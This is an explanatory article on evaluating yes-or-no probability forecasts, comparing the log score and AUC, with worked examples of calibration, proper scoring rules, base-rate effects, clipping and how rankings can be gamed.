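# Log score and AUC for yes-or-no probability forecasts: why they disagree, and what a change in base rate does to each

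## Forecasts, outcomes and base rates

The log score and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) measure how good a set of probability forecasts turned out to be for yes-or-no questions, such as whether it will rain tomorrow or whether a patient has pneumonia. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, averaged over all the questions. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts and, ties aside, equals the chance that a randomly chosen event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event. The two measures can disagree about which of two forecasters is better. The log score also shifts when events become rarer or more common, even if forecasters' skill stays the same.

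A binary forecast is a number p between 0 and 1, the forecaster's probability that the event will happen. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A case is a forecast with its outcome, and a record is a list of cases. Coding outcomes this way requires an exact definition of the event. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) evaluates Australian thunderstorm forecasts and defines the event as at least one lightning strike within 10 km of the centre of a grid cell during a set 24-hour period.

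The base rate, written b, is the share of cases in a record in which the event happened. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) lists ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those ten occasions, so b was 0.3. Medical papers call the base rate prevalence. Meteorologists use the term climatology, which usually means the long-run frequency at a place. The base rate depends only on the cases in the record, so adding a dry season to a record of rain forecasts lowers b even if nobody changes how they forecast.

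### Calibration and discrimination

A single outcome is not enough to check a probability forecast. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, she may have misjudged the probability, or it may have been one of the two dry days in ten that her forecast allowed for. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, uses rain forecasts from the UK Met Office as an example. Over a long run of days with an 80% forecast, it should rain on about 80% of them. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. Similarly, Dawid (1982) writes in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that if a forecaster is well calibrated, 30% of the events to which he assigns a probability of 30% happen in the long run.

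Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events from non-events, regardless of the particular numbers used. Forecasts can easily have calibration without discrimination, or discrimination without calibration. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who says 30% every day is calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days she gives that forecast, but her listeners can't tell which days will be wet. Another forecaster says 2% on each of the three wet days and 1% on each of the seven dry ones. He is badly calibrated, because it rains every time he says 2%, but his discrimination is perfect, because every wet day has a higher forecast than every dry day. A listener who worked out the pattern could plan for all ten days correctly.

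Dawid remarked that a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain will be calibrated, but that calibration alone does not make the forecasts good. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) gives an example from football matches in Italy's Serie A, where the base-rate forecast was close to perfectly calibrated but had almost no discrimination. A statistical model and the betting market were both well calibrated on the same matches, but the market forecast better because its probabilities were sharper, meaning further from the average and closer to 0 or 1.

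So calibration alone is a poor test of expertise. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give a stronger reason, citing a 1998 theorem by Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster can follow a procedure which guarantees calibration in the long run whatever the weather does. Someone who knows no meteorology could therefore pass. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, places all calibrated experts between the perfect forecaster, who says only 0 or 1 and is always right, and the useless forecaster, who repeats the probability the listener already held.

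Most working forecasters have some of each property. Brier also tabulated a longer series of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecaster had said less than 20%, it rained 7% of the time, and when he had said 80% or more, it rained 50% of the time. He could evidently tell days when rain was likely from days when it was unlikely, but his high probabilities were much too high. Brier advised that he adjust his scale.

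As that advice suggests, one of the two faults is easier to repair than the other. Someone other than the forecaster can often correct bad calibration. If it rained on 40% of the days that she called 70%, we can read each of her 70s as a 40. Foster and Hart show how to make such corrections as the forecasts come in, using only past days. Relabelling can't help a forecaster who says 30% every day, because every day would get the same new label and her forecasts still wouldn't separate rainy days from dry ones.

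### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

A scoring rule turns one forecast and one outcome into a number. Here the number is a penalty, so lower is better, and a forecaster's score is the average penalty over her record. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is q minimizes her expected penalty by reporting q. It is strictly proper if q is the only report that does so.

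The most obvious penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome, |p − y|, but it isn't proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she says 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she says 1, she expects 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, so she does better by claiming a certainty she doesn't have. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that under this rule exaggerating to 0 or 1 lowers the expected penalty for every belief except exactly 50%. Meteorologists use the term "hedging" for reporting something other than one's belief.

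Squaring the distance cures the problem. The result is the Brier score, the simplest strictly proper rule in common use:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

For a forecaster who believes q and says p, the expected penalty on one case is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when she reports the probability she believes. With q = 0.7, her expected penalty is now 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she reports 1. The log score is also strictly proper, though its formula is different.

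The algebra behind propriety matters even when every forecaster is honest, though propriety is usually presented as protection against dishonest ones. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include an exercise in which Alice and Babur forecast a long series of independent events, and only Alice has the probability right. Under any strictly proper rule, Alice will have the better average score in the long run. Under the Brier score, her lead is the square of the error in Babur's probability.

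Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that the misclassification rate, the share of forecasts that fall on the wrong side of 50%, is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% can do no better than to say 70%, but she expects the same misclassification rate if she says 51% or 99%. A low rate therefore doesn't show that her probabilities are accurate.

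Brier's original score added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which gives exactly twice the modern figure for a binary question. The numbers from his paper below are halved to match current usage.

On the ten days with three wet ones, the forecaster who says 30% every day has a Brier score of 0.21. The forecaster who says 2% before each wet day and 1% before each dry one discriminates perfectly but has a worse score, 0.288. A calibrated forecaster doesn't always score better, because the result depends on how badly miscalibrated the other one is. Foster and Hart imagine weather that alternates between wet and dry days, and a forecaster who says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one. He is miscalibrated, but his Brier score of 0.0625 is better than the 0.25 of a calibrated forecaster who says 50% every day.

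### The base-rate forecast, entropy and skill

A forecaster who can't tell one case from another has to say the same thing every time, and the best thing to say is the base rate. The algebra is the same as before. If she always says c, her Brier score over a record with base rate b is b(1 − b) + (c − b)², which is lowest at c = b. This is the base-rate forecast:

p = b in every case, with a Brier score of b(1 − b)

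Brier made the point with his ten-day example, in which a constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.21 and a constant 0.2, which a forecaster might have taken from older climate records, scores 0.22. Nobody knows the base rate of a period before it is over, and Brier thought a forecaster who sensed that a period would be wetter than usual should get credit for it, even if she could not say which days would be wet.

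The base-rate forecast has a log score too. A share b of the cases are events, and each costs −ln b; the remaining share 1 − b are non-events, and each costs −ln(1 − b). The average is

H(b) = −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b)

In information theory, H(b) is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its uncertainty. It is zero when the event always happens or never does, and it peaks at ln 2 when the base rate is 50%. No constant forecast can get a better log score than H(b) on a record with base rate b.

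| Base rate | Brier score of the base-rate forecast, b(1 − b) | Log score of the base-rate forecast, H(b) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 |

Every row of the table describes a forecaster with no discrimination. The scores improve down the table because the outcome is less uncertain when the event is rarer.

It is therefore common to report a score relative to a reference. With penalties whose best possible value is zero, the skill score is

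skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference forecaster's score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, the reference gets 0, and anyone worse than the reference gets a negative score. The reference is usually the base-rate forecast. *Validating and updating a risk model for pneumonia*, for example, compares a model's Brier score with the base-rate forecast's score, which is prevalence times one minus prevalence, and with the score of a coin flip. Brier's ten actual forecasts scored about 0.095, where the base-rate forecast would have scored 0.21. Their skill was therefore about 0.55, meaning that their penalty was smaller than the base-rate forecast's by a little over half. Skill scores also have faults. For example, converting a proper score into a skill score can make it improper.

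### A record of five cases

A small record is enough to work both measures by hand:

| Case | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 |

Three of the five events happened, so the base rate is 60%, and a base-rate forecast would give 0.6 for every event. The actual forecasts average 0.52, slightly below the base rate. The forecaster was on the right side of 50% three times. The exceptions were case 3, which did not happen although she thought it more likely than not, and case 4, which happened although she gave it 30%. Her calibration can't be judged from these five cases because each forecast value appears only once. Comparing her forecasts with how often the events happened would take many more cases at each value.

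### Same cases, different cases

People compare scores in two situations which look alike on the page and need different treatment.

In one kind of comparison, several forecasters answer the same questions. Dimitriadis and colleagues list next-day forecasts of solar flares from four institutions, all tested on the same set of days in 2016 and 2017. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has the best Brier score, 0.144, and Trinity College Dublin the worst, 0.193. Because the days are the same, all four face the same base rate and the same mix of easy and hard days. When Loveday and colleagues compared thunderstorm forecasts, they kept the cases the same by dropping any place and time for which even one system had no forecast, so that no system could gain by skipping hard cases. If the log score and AUC disagree in a comparison like this, a difference in base rate between forecasters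 cannot be the reason. The disagreement must come from the forecasts and the aspects of them that each measure assesses.

In the other situation the questions differ, as when someone compares this year's score with last year's, or a model's score at one hospital with its score at another. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, hold that scores can be compared directly only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Otherwise the scores mix the forecaster's quality with how predictable the cases were, and the better score may come from the easier place or season. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which maintains a guide to the subject for meteorologists, warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any real skill.

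The entropy figures show how much the base rate can affect the log score. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.693. If she moves to a town where it rains one day in ten, looks up the local frequency and says 10% every day, she scores 0.325. Her log score more than halves even though she is no better at telling wet days from dry ones.

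## How the log score works

For a single case, the log score's penalty is −ln p if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't. One formula covers both outcomes:

penalty = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Gneiting and Raftery trace the log score back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, where they also find the general idea of a proper score. Meteorologists also call the log score the ignorance score. Some papers leave out the minus sign so that higher is better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats scores as penalties.

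Here is the record of five cases again, with the penalties filled in:

| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Probability given to what happened | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1054 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3567 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9163 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.2040 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1054 |

The forecaster's log score is the average, 0.538. Forecasting the base rate of 0.6 every time would have scored 0.673, and forecasting 0.5 would have scored 0.693, so she did better than both.

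If she had said 0.11 in case 4 instead of 0.3, the penalty for that case would be 2.2073 and her score would rise to 0.738. That is worse than a coin-flipper's score, even though the order of her five forecasts is unchanged.

Dividing the probability assigned to the actual outcome by a given factor always adds the same amount to the log penalty. Halving it adds ln 2, or about 0.693, whether the forecaster goes from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%. Under the Brier score, the first change adds 0.32 to the penalty and the second adds only 0.02.

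The total penalty is also minus the logarithm of the product of the probabilities in the fourth column, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Here that product is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.068. If the forecaster regards the cases as independent, 0.068 is the probability she gave to this exact series of outcomes, which statisticians call the likelihood.

### Why honesty pays

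A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a penalty of

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p) = H(q) + D(q, p)

H(q) is the entropy from the previous section, and

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q, a measure of how far the report is from the belief. Writing ln(q/p) as ln q − ln p confirms that the two sides match. The forecaster can't change H(q), so all she can do is make D(q, p) small.

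It is never below zero. For any positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, and the two sides are equal only at x = 1. So, for q strictly between 0 and 1,

−D(q, p) = q ln(p/q) + (1 − q) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ (p − q) + ((1 − p) − (1 − q)) = 0

with equality only when p = q. If q is exactly 0 or 1, D reduces to −ln(1 − p) or −ln p, which again is zero only at p = q. The log score is therefore strictly proper.

D(q, p) corresponds to (p − q)² in the Brier score, but it isn't symmetrical. Say the chance of rain is 70%, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 50%. Both are off by 20 points, which adds 0.04 to each forecaster's expected penalty under the Brier score. Under the log score, the error adds 0.154 for the forecaster who said 90% and only 0.082 for the one who said 50%. Machete (2012) proves in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that, in general, the log score penalizes the overconfident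 error more when two errors are of equal size.

The asymmetry can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. If the overconfident forecaster says 88% instead of 90%, she is slightly closer to the truth than the forecaster who says 50%. Her expected Brier score is then better than the other forecaster's, but her expected log score is still worse.

### Log scores as money

A difference in log scores is also a difference in how fast two gamblers' money grows. The argument comes from Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), which describes a gambler who gets baseball results early, over an unreliable wire, and can still bet on them at even money. If he stakes everything on every tip, he maximizes his expected wealth, but eventually a tip is wrong and he goes broke. If he stakes a fixed fraction of his money each time, one fraction makes it grow fastest in the long run. When 60%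 of the tips are right, that fraction is 20%.

More generally, suppose a bookmaker takes bets on both outcomes and keeps no cut. Kelly showed that the gambler's money grows fastest if he spreads all of it over the outcomes in proportion to his own probabilities, ignoring the posted odds. Suppose he gives rain a probability p, and a winning dollar on rain returns α dollars. He puts a share p of his money on rain, so if it rains, he has pα times what he had before. The logarithm of his wealth has gone up by ln p + ln α. A second gambler with a different forecast faces the same α. When we subtract one from the other, the odds cancel, and only the difference between the logarithms of their forecasts is left. If A and B start with equal sums and bet this way on n cases, then

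ln(A's wealth ÷ B's wealth) = n × (B's log score − A's log score)

Suppose bettor A uses the five original forecasts and bettor B uses the same five, except with 0.11 in case 4. Each starts with $100 and bets at even money. A finishes with $218 and B with $80. A has 2.73 times as much, which is the ratio of their forecasts in case 4, 0.3 ÷ 0.11. Different odds would change both amounts but not their ratio.

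*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a gambler with the bookmaker in the same way. Even-money odds amount to a forecast of 50%, which scores 0.693. A scored better than that and made a profit, while B scored worse and lost money.

The link holds only if the bookmaker takes no cut and the gambler can reinvest his winnings. If the bookmaker takes a cut, the best stakes depend on the odds, and the cancellation fails. Kelly pointed out that a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week, without reinvesting, should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return. Log scores would then be a poor guide to his income. MacKay adds that Kelly's stakes are risky for anyone who overestimates their edge, and that gamblers commonly bet only a fraction of them.

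### Scores as losses over many decisions

Most people use forecasts for decisions other than bets. A council, for example, must decide each evening whether to salt the roads. In units where the two costs add up to 1, salting on a night without frost costs t, and failing to salt on a frosty night costs 1 − t. If the probability of frost is q, salting has an expected cost of (1 − q)t and not salting has an expected cost of q(1 − t). Salting has the lower expected cost whenever q is above t, so t is the council's threshold. A council that fears ice far more than wasted salt might have a threshold of 5%.

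For each threshold, we can work out what a council would lose by following a given forecaster. The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no questions is a weighted average of these losses over all thresholds. The philosopher Levinstein reads this average as a practical measure of a probability's worth, the loss we should expect from relying on it when we don't know which decision we will face. Proper scores differ only in how much weight they put on each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and the log score gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)).

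If the forecast was p and there was frost, every council with a threshold t above p left its roads unsalted and lost 1 − t. Multiplying that loss by the weight, 1/(t(1 − t)), leaves 1/t, and adding up 1/t over all thresholds from p to 1 gives the log penalty, −ln p. If there was no frost, every council with a threshold below p wasted t. The weighted loss is then 1/(1 − t), which adds up to −ln(1 − p) over all thresholds from 0 to p. With a constant weight of 2 instead, the totals are the Brier penalties, (1 − p)² for frost and p² for no frost.

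The two sets of weights are very different near 0, and near 1 they differ in the same way:

| Thresholds | Total weight in the Brier score | Total weight in the log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.018 | 2.31 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.18 | 2.40 |
| 10% to 50% | 0.80 | 2.20 |

In the log score, the range from 0.1% to 1% counts for slightly more than the range from 10% to 50%. The range from 0.01% to 0.1% counts for about as much again, as does each further tenfold reduction. Probabilities near 0% or 100% therefore dominate the log score, though they hardly matter in the Brier score.

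Dimitriadis and colleagues conclude that if one forecaster causes smaller losses than another at every threshold, she has the better score under every proper rule. The choice of rule matters only when each forecaster is better at some thresholds.

### Does the choice change the ranking?

Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, used several strictly proper scores to rank ten members of the public who had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events. The rank correlation between the Brier and log orders was only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The forecaster in third place by Brier score came last by log score, and the one in fourth place came first. Earlier researchers had mostly found that the popular proper scores ranked forecasters similarly.

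They also compared 624 forecasters with the average forecast of the crowd. The crowd average beat 519 of them by Brier score, an example of the "wisdom of crowds". It beat only 333 under another strictly proper score, which puts most of its weight on low thresholds. The questions were worded so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, such as a new leader or a new conflict. The average was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it gave low probabilities to some changes that did happen, and this score penalized those misses heavily.

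Ten forecasters and 21 questions are too few to show how often rankings change in general. The crowd result is more reliable, but it was similar under both scores, with the crowd beating a little over 80% of individuals on each of the Brier and log scores. Merkle and Steyvers recommend first deciding how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, then choosing a score to match. They found that once this ratio was fixed at a moderate value, the remaining choice of score usually made little difference. The Brier and log scores are an exception, because both penalize the two kinds of error symmetrically, yet their rankings correlated at 0.15.

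### Forecasts of 0 and 1

The forecaster who dropped from third to last had made extreme forecasts, and some were wrong. A forecast of 0 for something that then happens has a log score of −ln 0, which is infinite, and so does a forecast of 1 for something that doesn't happen. One such mistake makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts are. One of the solar flare forecasts in the previous section has an infinite log score for this reason. MacKay mentions Cromwell's rule, the advice never to give a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish army to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

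People who publish log scores usually avoid infinite penalties by clipping the forecasts. They choose a small number ε, raise every forecast below ε to ε, and lower every forecast above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. The largest possible penalty is then −ln ε, which is 4.6 for an ε of 1% and 9.2 for an ε of 0.01%. Clipping removes the decision thresholds below ε and above 1 − ε from the score. The clipped score is still proper, but no longer strictly so, because every forecast between 0 and ε now gets the same penalty for a given outcome.

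The choice of ε can change which forecaster scores better. Merkle and Steyvers couldn't share their ten forecasters' answers, so they published an artificial set that imitates them. In that set, the first forecaster gives a probability of 0 to two things that happened. At their ε of 0.01%, the first forecaster scores 1.07, much worse than the second's 0.69. At an ε of 1%, the second still scores 0.69, but the first improves to 0.64. If a record contains any confident mistakes, its published log score therefore means little without the clipping limits.

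### Selten's objection

The economist Reinhard Selten thought the infinite penalty was a good reason to reject the log score. In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), he showed that only the Brier score, up to a change of scale, has four properties he considered desirable. He complained that the log score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call something impossible when it is merely very improbable. The log score also gives great weight to small differences between small probabilities, a value judgment he found unacceptable.

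A simple example supports his view. Suppose something happens once in 1,000 trials. One theory always gives it a probability of 0, and another always gives it 50%. Most people would say that the first theory is nearly right and the second is useless, and the Brier scores, 0.001 and 0.25, rank them in the same order. But the log scores are infinity and 0.693, which rank the second theory above the first.

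One defence of the log score is its link with betting. As MacKay points out, a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome is ruined, so an infinite penalty is accurate for him. But few people who write "0%" on a questionnaire would bet their savings that the event won't happen.

Likelihood gives a better argument. Suppose a listener initially trusts two forecasters equally and treats their probabilities as rival hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the five-case record should leave her trusting the original forecasts 2.73 times as much as the version with 0.11. She can calculate this ratio from the difference in log scores and the number of cases, but not from Brier scores. By the same reasoning, if something happens that a hypothesis gave a probability of 0, the hypothesis is refuted for good. Selten could accept all this and still object, because he wanted to compare how well theories predict,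 and a strictly false theory can still predict well.

Defenders also point out that the log score depends only on the probability given to what happened. This distinguishes it from the Brier score only when there are at least three possible outcomes. On a yes-or-no question, the probability of what happened fixes the probability of what didn't, so the Brier score also depends only on the probability of what happened. MacKay illustrates the difference with a football match between Brazil and Ghana. One forecaster gives 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss. Another gives 55%, 45% and 0. Brazil wins. The second forecaster gave the result a higher probability and so has the better log score, but the first has the better Brier score, because the Brier score also depends on how each forecaster divided the remaining probability between a draw and a loss. McCutcheon, in *In Favor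 of Logarithmic Scoring*, builds on a half-century-old theorem that, with at least three possible outcomes, the log score is the only proper score that depends only on the probability of what happened.

A related property does carry over to yes-or-no questions. When an event happens, the total log penalty is the same whether the organizer asks about it directly or splits it into steps. Suppose a forecaster gives a team a 50% chance of reaching the final and a 40% chance of winning it if they get there, and they do both. Her two log penalties add up to 1.609, the same as the penalty for a single forecast of 20% that they would win the tournament. Under the Brier score, the penalty is 0.61 for the two questions together and 0.64 for the single question.

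Selten's complaint that the log score contains a value judgment still stands, but the Brier score contains one too, because weighting all thresholds equally is also a choice. The difference between forecasts of 0.1% and 0.01% matters to a dam inspector who must act on a risk of one in 1,000, but not to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. That difference has almost no effect on the Brier score.

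### When the recorded outcome is wrong

The proof that honest forecasts get the best expected log score assumes that outcomes are recorded correctly. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that they often aren't. The betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially, and an automated search system that researchers used to determine answers got 1% to 5% of them wrong.

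They work out what this does to the log score in a simple model. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a share η of the outcomes, picked at random, is recorded the wrong way round. A forecaster who always reports the true probability expects a score of 0.5 + η. Another forecaster also knows the true probabilities but clamps them, never going below t or above 1 − t. This is the same operation as clipping, except that the forecaster does it herself. Her expected score is

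0.5 + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t)

which is lowest at t = 2η/(1 + 2η). At that setting, she beats the honest forecaster by 2η − ln(1 + 2η), which is positive for any error rate above zero and below one half.

If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the best limits are about 9% and 91%, and the gain is less than 0.005 on a score of 0.55. If 1% are wrong, the gain is about 0.0002. The effect is therefore tiny in this model, but it can be much larger when a dataset has many near-certain questions. Suppose the true probability is 0.1% and 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly. About 1.1% of such questions will be recorded as "yes", mostly by mistake. A forecaster who reports the true probability of 0.1% expects a log score of 0.077, while one who says 1.1% expects 0.060, about a fifth less. Saying 1.1% also improves the expected Brier score, but only by 0.0001.

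## How the AUC works

To turn a probability forecast into a yes-or-no prediction, we pick a threshold and predict the event whenever the forecast is above it. Two rates then describe how the predictions turned out:

hit rate = events we predicted ÷ all events

false alarm rate = non-events we wrongly predicted ÷ all non-events

Doctors call the hit rate "sensitivity", and they call one minus the false alarm rate "specificity". The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold falls from 1 to 0.

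The record of five cases has three events, with forecasts of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and two non-events, with forecasts of 0.6 and 0.1. Lowering the threshold past one forecast at a time gives six points:

| Threshold | Cases we predict will happen | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 1, 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
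| 0.05 | all five | 1 | 1 |

These points form a staircase when the false alarm rate is on the horizontal axis. Each event moves the curve up by a third, and each non-event moves it right by a half. The staircase is 2/3 high over the left half of the axis and 1 high over the right half, so the area under it, the AUC, is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/6, or 0.833.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Three events and two non-events make six pairs, and the event had the higher forecast in five of them. The exception is the pair of case 4, an event with a forecast of 0.3, and case 3, a non-event with a forecast of 0.6. The two methods agree because each non-event adds a vertical strip under the curve, whose height is the share of events with a higher forecast than that non-event.

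A tie counts as half a pair. If the forecaster had said 0.6 in case 4 as well as in case 3, the curve would have a diagonal segment there, and the AUC would be 5.5/6. A base-rate forecast ties every pair, so its ROC curve is the diagonal of the square and its AUC is 0.5. A forecaster with an AUC below 0.5 would have done better by reversing her ranking. If every case in the record is an event, there are no pairs, so the AUC is undefined. The count includes every pair of an event and a non-event, even if the two come from questions on unrelated subjects.

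### Only the order matters

Changing the forecast in case 4 from 0.3 to 0.11 made the log score much worse. But the AUC is still 0.833 because 0.11, like 0.3, lies between 0.1 and 0.6, so every pair keeps its order.

Any strictly increasing transformation of the forecasts leaves the ROC curve and the AUC unchanged. If we divided all five forecasts by 100, they would all be below 1%, and the forecaster's AUC would stay at 0.833 while her log score rose to 3.10. We can also calculate an AUC for values that aren't probabilities, such as blood test results or credit scores, provided that higher values are meant to indicate a higher chance of the event. The AUC doesn't depend directly on the base rate, since the hit rate uses only events and the false alarm rate uses only non-events.

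### From radar to medicine and weather

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the ROC curve back to radar. During the Second World War, engineers studied how the threshold for reporting a signal affected the rates of hits and false alarms, but they plotted the two rates against each other only after the war. Psychologists then used the curve to study perception. In one of their standard experiments, a subject gets two stimuli and has to say which one contains a signal. The AUC is the share of these choices that someone would get right by always picking the stimulus with the higher score.

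Radiologists adopted the method because finding a blurry tumour on an X-ray is a similar task. A 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil in the journal *Radiology* is often cited for the fact that the AUC equals the share of correctly ordered pairs. The World Meteorological Organization requires ROC curves for checking long-range temperature forecasts, according to *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting, Vogel and Walz, 2019). The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses the AUC in a supplementary headline score for extreme wind.

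Banks use a rescaled AUC called the Gini coefficient, which equals 2 × AUC − 1. *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure…* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2013) calls the Gini coefficient the most widely used measure of credit scorecards in British and EU retail banking, and estimates that more than 6,000 scientific papers a year were using the AUC. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. The AUC was the most common measure at the health conference and second to plain accuracy at the other two. Fewer than 5% of papers used the log score.

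### Honest rankings

A forecaster who knows she will be judged by AUC has to decide only how to order her cases. Byrne (2015) shows in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* that ranking them by how likely she thinks each is to be a yes isn't always her best strategy, so the AUC is not proper in general.

His counterexample has four cases, pictured here as four towns in the path of a storm. The forecaster believes that the storm will hit towns 1 and 2 together with probability 1/2, town 3 alone with probability 7/16, or town 4 alone with probability 1/16. Her honest ranking has towns 1 and 2 tied at the top, then town 3, then town 4. She could instead move town 3 to the top, for example by giving it 51% instead of 44%.

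| Where the storm hits | Probability | AUC of the honest ranking | AUC with town 3 on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Town 3 | 7/16 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Town 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected AUC | | 31/48 | 33/48 |

So she expects a better AUC if she exaggerates the risk to town 3, because the number of pairs depends on which towns the storm hits. If it hits towns 1 and 2, there are four pairs, and moving town 3 up puts two of them in the wrong order. If it hits only town 3, there are three pairs, and the move corrects the order of two. The gain is slightly less likely than the loss, but it is a larger share of the pairs. If the organizer used the number of correctly ordered pairs without dividing by the total, she would expect 2.44 from the honest ranking and 2.31 from the other. Byrne proves that an honest ranking always maximizes this expected count.

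He also gives two conditions under which the AUC itself does. One is that the forecaster knows in advance how many events there will be, because the number of pairs is then fixed. This was the case in a competition on the website Kaggle, where entrants had to predict which of 8,960 possible links in a social network existed and knew that exactly half did.

The other condition is that the forecaster regards the outcomes as independent. Swapping two cases in her ranking can change her AUC only if exactly one of them happens. If the outcomes are independent, learning which one happened would give her no information about the other cases, and therefore none about the number of pairs. So she does best to rank the likelier case higher.

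Independence is a strong assumption about someone's beliefs. As Byrne points out, it implies that she would learn nothing about the last outcome from seeing all the others. In another of his examples, a forecaster ranks 100 cases, ten of which have some special feature, and can't decide between two models:

| | Chance of the event with the feature | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% |
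| Model B | 95% | 90% |
| Average of the two | 67.5% | 70% |

The honest ranking, which puts the ten special cases last, has an expected AUC of 0.496, while the opposite ranking has 0.504. Model B predicts few non-events, so it gives only about 860 pairs of an event and a non-event, compared with about 2,500 under model A. Each pair therefore counts for more in the AUC if model B is right, and model B ranks the special cases at the top. The problem would disappear if both models ranked the cases in the same order and treated the outcomes as independent.

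These examples work only when the outcomes depend heavily on one another, and the gains from dishonesty are small, so I don't expect them to matter much in practice.

 A bigger danger arises when the forecaster sees each outcome before she makes the next forecast.

Byrne shows that the forecaster can then guarantee a perfect AUC without any ability to predict the outcomes. Each new forecast only has to lie above all her forecasts for past non-events and below all her forecasts for past events. For example, she says 50% on the first day, and it rains. Her next four forecasts are 25% (dry), 37.5% (rain), 31.25% (rain) and 28.125% (dry). Every wet day has a higher forecast than every dry day, so her AUC is 1. Her log score is 0.691, almost the same as the 0.693 she would have got by saying 50% every day.

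Even when Byrne's conditions hold, the AUC gives the forecaster an incentive only to rank the cases in the right order. She can raise or lower her probabilities without affecting her expected AUC, as long as their order stays the same. If she thinks two cases are equally likely, she can also rank either one higher without affecting it.

### Dents and the concave hull

After the first two events, the ROC curve of the five-case record runs to the right for case 3 and then goes up again for case 4, which leaves a dent. A curve without dents is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. Gneiting and colleagues state that the ROC curve is concave exactly when the frequency of the event never falls as the forecast rises. It falls in this record because the event happened in the case with a forecast of 0.3 but not in the case with a forecast of 0.6.

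Almost every ROC curve from real data has dents. Even if a forecaster has all the probabilities right, some unlikely things will happen and some likelier ones won't, and each such reversal can leave a dent.

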